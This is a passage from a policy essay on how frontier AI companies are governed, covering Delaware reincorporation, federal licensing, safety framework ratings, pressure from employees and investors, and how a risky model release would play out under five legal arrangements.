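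The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested making companies pay for uninsurable risks when smaller accidents occur. If a model caused modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to reflect what might have happened. Companies would face these damages while they could still pay them, but juries would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened.

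Liability and a public duty complement each other. Strict liability compensates victims, which the duty may not do, and it covers dangers that nobody listed in advance. The duty allows a court to stop a release before anyone gets hurt, which is essential when the company could not pay for the harm.

### Could companies escape the duty?

The internal affairs doctrine applies the law of the state of incorporation to directors' duties and to a company's other dealings with its directors and stockholders. Without the doctrine, a director might owe different duties in each state where the company did business.

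A company can therefore escape a Delaware statute on directors' duties by reincorporating in another state. Tesla left for Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge canceled Elon Musk's pay package, which Delaware's Supreme Court later restored. *The New Political Economy of Delaware Corporate Lawmaking* (Kahan and Rock, 2026) lists the travel site Tripadvisor and the dating company Match among those that chose Nevada, whose company law is unusually lax. Meta considered leaving Delaware but had not done so when the paper was written. Texas has created a business court and made it harder for stockholders to sue directors or inspect company records.

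Delaware changed its law under this pressure. In February 2024 a judge struck down much of an agreement that gave the founder of Moelis, an investment bank, control over many of the board's decisions. Within 33 days of the ruling, before anyone had appealed, lawyers proposed an amendment to allow such agreements, and the legislature passed it that summer. In 2025 the legislature protected certain deals between companies and their controlling stockholders from lawsuits, and restricted stockholders' access to company records. Kahan and Rock take no position on whether these changes were good policy, but they think companies learned from them that "Delaware can be threatened and will quickly cave".

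They explain that the most credible threats to leave Delaware come from companies whose controlling stockholders hold shares with extra votes, because nobody else can block a move. Alphabet and Meta are such companies, and the special stock that Anthropic's founders hold gives them similar power. Delaware is therefore an unpromising place to enact a strict duty on AI companies' directors. But Delaware's 2024 amendment could help companies that want to bind themselves. It appears to let a company sign a contract giving a stockholder a veto, so Anthropic could give its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to block the release of a dangerous model.

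Another state could try to impose its own rules on directors. California has a statute that applies parts of its company law to some businesses incorporated elsewhere, but Delaware's Supreme Court refused to follow it in 2005. Kahan and Rock suspect that courts outside Delaware will become less deferential. They cite a stockholder of United Airlines, a Delaware company, who sued in Illinois in 2025 to see its records under Illinois law. If Delaware closes company records to stockholders, more of them will sue in other states to see those records.

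A duty on the company itself would be harder to escape. SB 53, for instance, applies to a developer wherever it is incorporated. In 2023, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. But California would find it much harder to regulate a dangerous test in a Texas data center, especially if the company never offered the model to Californians.

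A federal license would close that gap. The owner of a nuclear plant needs one regardless of where it is incorporated, and AI companies could need one to train or release models above a certain level of capability. To get the license, a company would have to accept the public duty. Officials could then suspend a company's license, as they can with broadcasters. The law would have to allow suspensions only for safety reasons, to keep officials from punishing political opponents. Licensing could also protect large companies from new competitors that cannot afford the process.

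A federal charter, as in Warren's bill, would go further by replacing state law on directors' duties. Kahan and Rock think federal intervention is more likely than it used to be because Delaware now has critics in both parties, and they can imagine Musk and Warren campaigning together for it.

### Competition from abroad

Federal law would not stop a company from developing models in another country. Strine worries that small tax havens will compete for AI businesses by selling them protection from liability, and wants rich countries to agree not to recognize that protection. Most large developers would find it hard to give up American and European customers. The EU's law relies on this by regulating access to its market, and an American duty could likewise apply to any developer that sold its models in the United States.

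The harder objection is that American companies would fall behind foreign rivals while waiting for test results. This would be a serious problem if the duty delayed most new models, which is another reason to keep it narrow. The objection is much weaker in the water-treatment example. If a foreign company released an equally dangerous model, American towns would need better defenses at their plants, and they would gain nothing from a second model that helped the attackers.

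Gatti thinks an international approach would be best, since AI affects every country, but is unsure whether the EU's rules for foreign companies will encourage cooperation or resentment. Even an agreement among the largest markets would have little power over a foreign developer that released its model weights for free, because the developer may have no customers to lose and people anywhere could download the model before regulators knew about it.

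## How do the arrangements compare in practice?

Existing laws seldom stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, so the public depends heavily on how each company governs itself. OpenAI and Anthropic chose unusual structures so that safety would sometimes come before profit. There is little evidence that these structures have changed what the companies do.

### Does legal form change conduct?

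The most direct comparison is *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a November report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies. It compares the business structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies have done.

Lévesque finds that an ordinary corporation, a public benefit corporation (PBC) under a charity and a PBC with a trust behave alike when safety gets expensive, which suggests that legal form doesn't control conduct. All three started from the belief that AI is too important to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, but they "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle conflicts in favor of their financial interests. The main reason is the cost of training and running models, which forces AI companies to keep raising money. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue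 of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Selling shares to the public should add to the pressure, according to *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), the announcement of the report. But going public also lets advocates use shareholder activism and the stricter disclosure rules for listed companies.

Activists can buy shares, propose resolutions and question directors at the annual meeting, but at Anthropic the founders' 50.1 percent of the votes could defeat almost any resolution. Securities law could be more useful. If a listed company told investors that it always finished certain safety tests before a release, and it didn't, investors could sue when the truth came out and the share price fell. However, securities law punishes a company for misleading investors about a risk, not for taking it. It also does little about vague promises. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus,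 but the motto was not legally binding, as Ortutay notes.

Comparing three companies, one of each legal form, cannot separate the effects of form, founders and market position. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company focused on safety, and Ortutay reports that they have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, the founders may be the reason. Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits, while OpenAI needs outside investors. OpenAI's history allows a comparison within a single company, but its size and competitors changed along with its structure.

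Lévesque's main finding is more reliable than a ranking of the three arrangements would be, because it is about what they have in common. If three different structures all gave way to the same pressure, none of them was enough. They may still have had some effect, since Anthropic might have given up more without its trust.

Military work shows how hard the evidence is to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. This fits Lévesque's account, although working for a democratic country's armed forces isn't clearly against the public interest.

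Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* takes the opposite view. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which put its government business at risk. The article attributes the refusal to a structure in which the company filters commercial decisions through its mission. But the founders' convictions would explain the refusal just as well, and ordinary corporations sometimes do the same, as Google did when it gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested.

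### What companies promise in writing

A larger comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), rated the documents in which 12 companies say how they will manage catastrophic risks. The raters work or have worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit. They scored each document against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

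Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8 percent. Anthropic was 16 points above the median of 18 percent, but 20 points below the 54 percent that a company would have scored by copying the best practice of its peers on every criterion.

The scores were especially low on points that matter for enforcing a duty:

- All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept.
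- Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say.
- Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so the whole industry's standards could fall together.
- Seven scored zero on internal audits, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly what counts as a violation. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make their promises vague.

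These ratings measure whether a document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A careful company whose document contains few commitments would score badly. Anthropic's first place is consistent with its structure making the company safer, but also with its founders making it safer.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on more than their frameworks. In its July 2026 index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. It was an ordinary corporation throughout, so its legal form can't explain the rise. Mistral, a French company, came last despite the European Union's strict AI law. That isn't yet a fair test of regulation, because the EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until the following month.

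### Employees with shares

Scholars have offered several explanations for why companies give up their missions. One draws on the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company and plans to raise its profits by polluting. A stockholder who hates pollution will still sell, knowing that a few hundred shares won't decide the outcome. Boards that want to keep control therefore learn to let the company pollute more before a bidder can take it over.

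*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic defended themselves against stockholders but overlooked a greater danger from their employees and suppliers. These "superstakeholders," as the chapter calls them, also own stakes in the business and, unlike most stockholders, can cripple it by leaving.

Shares change what employees want. People who get only a salary usually prefer a stable company, because they could lose their jobs in a disaster and would gain little from a boom. Shares make it much more attractive to take risks for a big success. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, employees were waiting for a share sale that valued the company at nearly three times its value a year earlier. That is a convincing explanation of why so many of them threatened to leave, though Google's employees showed in 2018 that staff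 can also push a company away from profit.

The chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But somebody has to measure safety, and a board whose commitment to it was already weakening could manipulate the figures, so the chapter would prefer that an outside body like Anthropic's trust do the measuring. Share awards also tend to pay out after about three years, which may be long before the harm appears.

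Another idea is to raise money through debt whose terms depend on the company's mission, and to pay employees and suppliers in cash. For example, a company might not have to repay a bond if it met its social goals, or a cheap loan might turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission. But according to the chapter, few investors would want to buy such debt.

A public duty would not remove this pressure, because employees would keep their shares and still gain from an early release. Only rules about pay could change what they want. But a public duty would strongly counter the pressure if it covered every company the employees might move to. It would also help directors resist, since it is easier to refuse a demand to break the law than a demand to change one's mind.

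### Partners with computers

Investors and business partners can pressure a company even if they have no votes. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) distinguishes formal control, such as board seats and vetoes, from informal control over the money, computing power and knowledge that a startup needs. Even directors who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail. *Amoral Drift* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

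Weiss doubts that limits on investors' profits help much. Big technology companies often invest to get early access to new models or to find customers for their own services, and a cap on the value of their shares doesn't affect those benefits. A cap may even backfire, because investors who can't gain much from a company's long-term growth have less reason to accept lower sales now in return for a safer and more valuable business later.

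Weiss also points out that directors can fail through ignorance as well as greed. Outside directors have less reason than founders to favor profit, but they know less about the technology and may miss a danger a founder would notice.

Weiss thinks a structure like OpenAI's or Anthropic's is good policy only if it changes decisions and doesn't drive away the money and talent that responsible companies need. He doubts that it meets either condition. Anthropic's successful listing weakens his objection about money and talent, at least for a company growing that fast. A less successful startup might find investors harder to persuade.

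Under a public duty, a partner could still threaten to withhold money or chips. The threat would be less useful if the law forbade what the partner wanted, and partners that develop frontier models themselves, such as Google, would owe the same duty. So the duty would again offset some of the partner's influence. External verification could do more about outside directors' ignorance, because auditors would tell them much of what the insiders know.

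### Directors with nothing behind them

The legal scholars Ronit Levine-Schnur and Moran Ofir think that boards with both public-interest and investor-minded directors have a built-in weakness, which they call "fiduciary fragmentation" in *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The public-interest directors have no stockholders behind them, no money to withhold and no staff of their own, while people aligned with investors run the business and decide how to spend its resources. In another paper, which Fried and Reiter quote, Levine-Schnur and Ofir call these directors' influence "largely symbolic."

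That description is too harsh for OpenAI's safety committee, which has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to its chair's testimony. But the committee has no dedicated staff, which is the kind of weakness they describe.

A public duty could remove much of this problem. If the company had to put public safety first, no group of directors would have to argue for it alone, and a regulator that could go to court would give cautious directors the support they lack. The duty would not fund their staff, though, and investors or founders would still choose most directors unless the law changed that too.

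### One release under five arrangements

A hypothetical case shows how these differences would matter. Suppose a company has built a model that should bring in $100 million a week. One safety evaluation, which tests whether the model can help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus, will take eight more weeks, and the early results are mixed. The chief executive wants to release the model before a rival launches its own in ten days. The company has promised such evaluations "as appropriate" in its published framework, so an early release would not clearly break any existing law.

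The board might never vote on whether a model is safe enough to release. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides this after hearing from an internal advisory group, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say there. The discussion that follows assumes that the chief executive does bring the question to the board.

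In an **ordinary corporation**, the directors may release the model or wait, as long as they honestly think their choice is good for the company. Reading the early results and discussing them for an hour would probably satisfy their duties of care and oversight. Outsiders would hear about the unfinished evaluation if an employee spoke up, or perhaps from the risk summary that California makes large developers publish with a new model, which would come too late to prevent the release. Stockholders could sue afterwards if the company lost money, but only the executives, the board or a controlling stockholder could be expected to stop the release within ten days.

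The federal government might also intervene. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the government had acted twice in about five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models. Officials could try this under any of the five arrangements, but only if they knew about the problem and chose to act.

California law would require even an ordinary corporation to finish this evaluation before a release if its framework made the firmer promise to always do so. Directors who knowingly ignored that law would lose the protection of the business judgment rule. But the company could rewrite its framework first. California gives it 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change, and the model would already be out by then.

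The directors of a **public benefit corporation** (PBC) may openly delay a release for the public's sake, even at some cost to stockholders. Weiss thinks ordinary directors already have most of this freedom. A PBC's directors must weigh the people a virus could kill against $800 million in sales, but they may still choose the sales. Stockholders might first read about the decision in a report up to two years later. A large enough group of them could ask a court to stop the release, but only if they heard about it in time, and the court would probably defer to the directors.

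A **PBC with a trust** has the same rules for directors but a few more people who can object. Trustees who learned of the plan on the first day could demand the early results, question the directors they had elected and replace them if necessary. A new majority on the board could then stop the release. Ten days is long enough for this if somebody tells the trustees. Anthropic must give its trust advance notice of certain major actions, but this requirement may not cover an ordinary release to customers.

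The trustees might also agree with the chief executive. A trustee who shared the founders' belief that safety depends on commercial success could see a fast release as part of the mission. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

In a **PBC controlled by a charity**, on terms like OpenAI's, the directors must ignore the $800 million because the decision concerns safety. They may still release the model early if they honestly believe this serves the mission. For example, they could argue that humanity is better off if customers choose their model over a less careful rival's. A company could make that argument before almost every launch. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert, also told Stokel-Walker that for people who sit on both boards, "it's hard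 not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

But the charity's safety committee could halt the release the same day. Its chair can attend the company's board meetings and would probably hear of the plan. An attorney general could go to court, but might not find out until the next quarterly meeting. Andrew Goldblatt argues, in an abstract published by LexBlog, that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers." He attributes this partly to the fact that lawmakers designed the PBC for businesses adding a public purpose, while OpenAI was a charity that adopted it to legitimize profit. In this case the committee could intervene at the right moment, but its members might decide that the early results are good enough.

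Under a **verified public duty** like the model duty, the directors would have much less choice. If the approved safety plan named the evaluation, the company could not release the model until the board and the regulator had the results. The directors could wait longer than eight weeks if the results alarmed them. An auditor who saw the testing schedule could warn the regulator, which could ask a court for an emergency order within days. The rival would owe the same duty, so it could launch in ten days only if it had finished its own evaluations. The company might still lose customers to the rival, which would give every developer a reason to start testing earlier.

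This comparison makes the public duty look better than it is, because nobody has tried it, while the other arrangements' faults have shown up in use. Under a public duty, the company might persuade the regulator to leave the virus evaluation out of the plan. The auditor might be too busy to notice the schedule, or officials might not want to hold back a popular product. The company's staff could also keep using the model during the eight weeks, since the rule about evaluations covers only releases. If the model turned out to be harmless, customers would have waited two months for no benefit.

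### Ways out

The arrangements also differ in how easily a company can abandon them. OpenAI's is probably the hardest existing arrangement to abandon, because the company would have to satisfy two attorneys general. But Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI might ask them to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to list its shares at a good price.

Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will deliberately choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. If they are right, investors will be able to remove the guardians in most voluntary arrangements. A company could not vote to escape a statutory duty that applied wherever it was incorporated, though a legislature could repeal the duty.

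The last row of this table describes a proposal, and the others describe existing arrangements.

| Arrangement | Duty owed to | Who enforces it | Evidence available to them | Main remedy | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | The corporation and its stockholders | Stockholders, through derivative suits | Some company records, and more once a suit survives dismissal | Damages paid to the company | No public duty to escape; can move to a state with laxer rules |
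| PBC | The corporation and its stockholders, though directors must weigh other interests | Stockholders with a large enough stake | A statement at least every two years, plus company records | A court order; damages are unlikely | A board proposal and, usually, a majority vote |
| PBC with a trust | As in any PBC; trustees serve the trust's purpose | Large stockholders for the directors' duty; the company and some long-term stockholders for the trust's terms | For trustees, information on request and notice of some major actions | Trustees can replace directors | A supermajority of stockholders can end the trust |
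| PBC controlled by a charity | The charity's directors owe duties to its mission and the public | Attorneys general | Regular meetings, an annual mission report and subpoenas | Court orders; the charity can also halt a release | Attorneys general agree to change the terms, or a court allows it |
| Verified public duty | The public | A regulator first, then attorneys general and nonprofits | Full audit reports and test results | An order stopping the release, surrender of gains, fines and bans | Repeal, weak enforcement or a move abroad |
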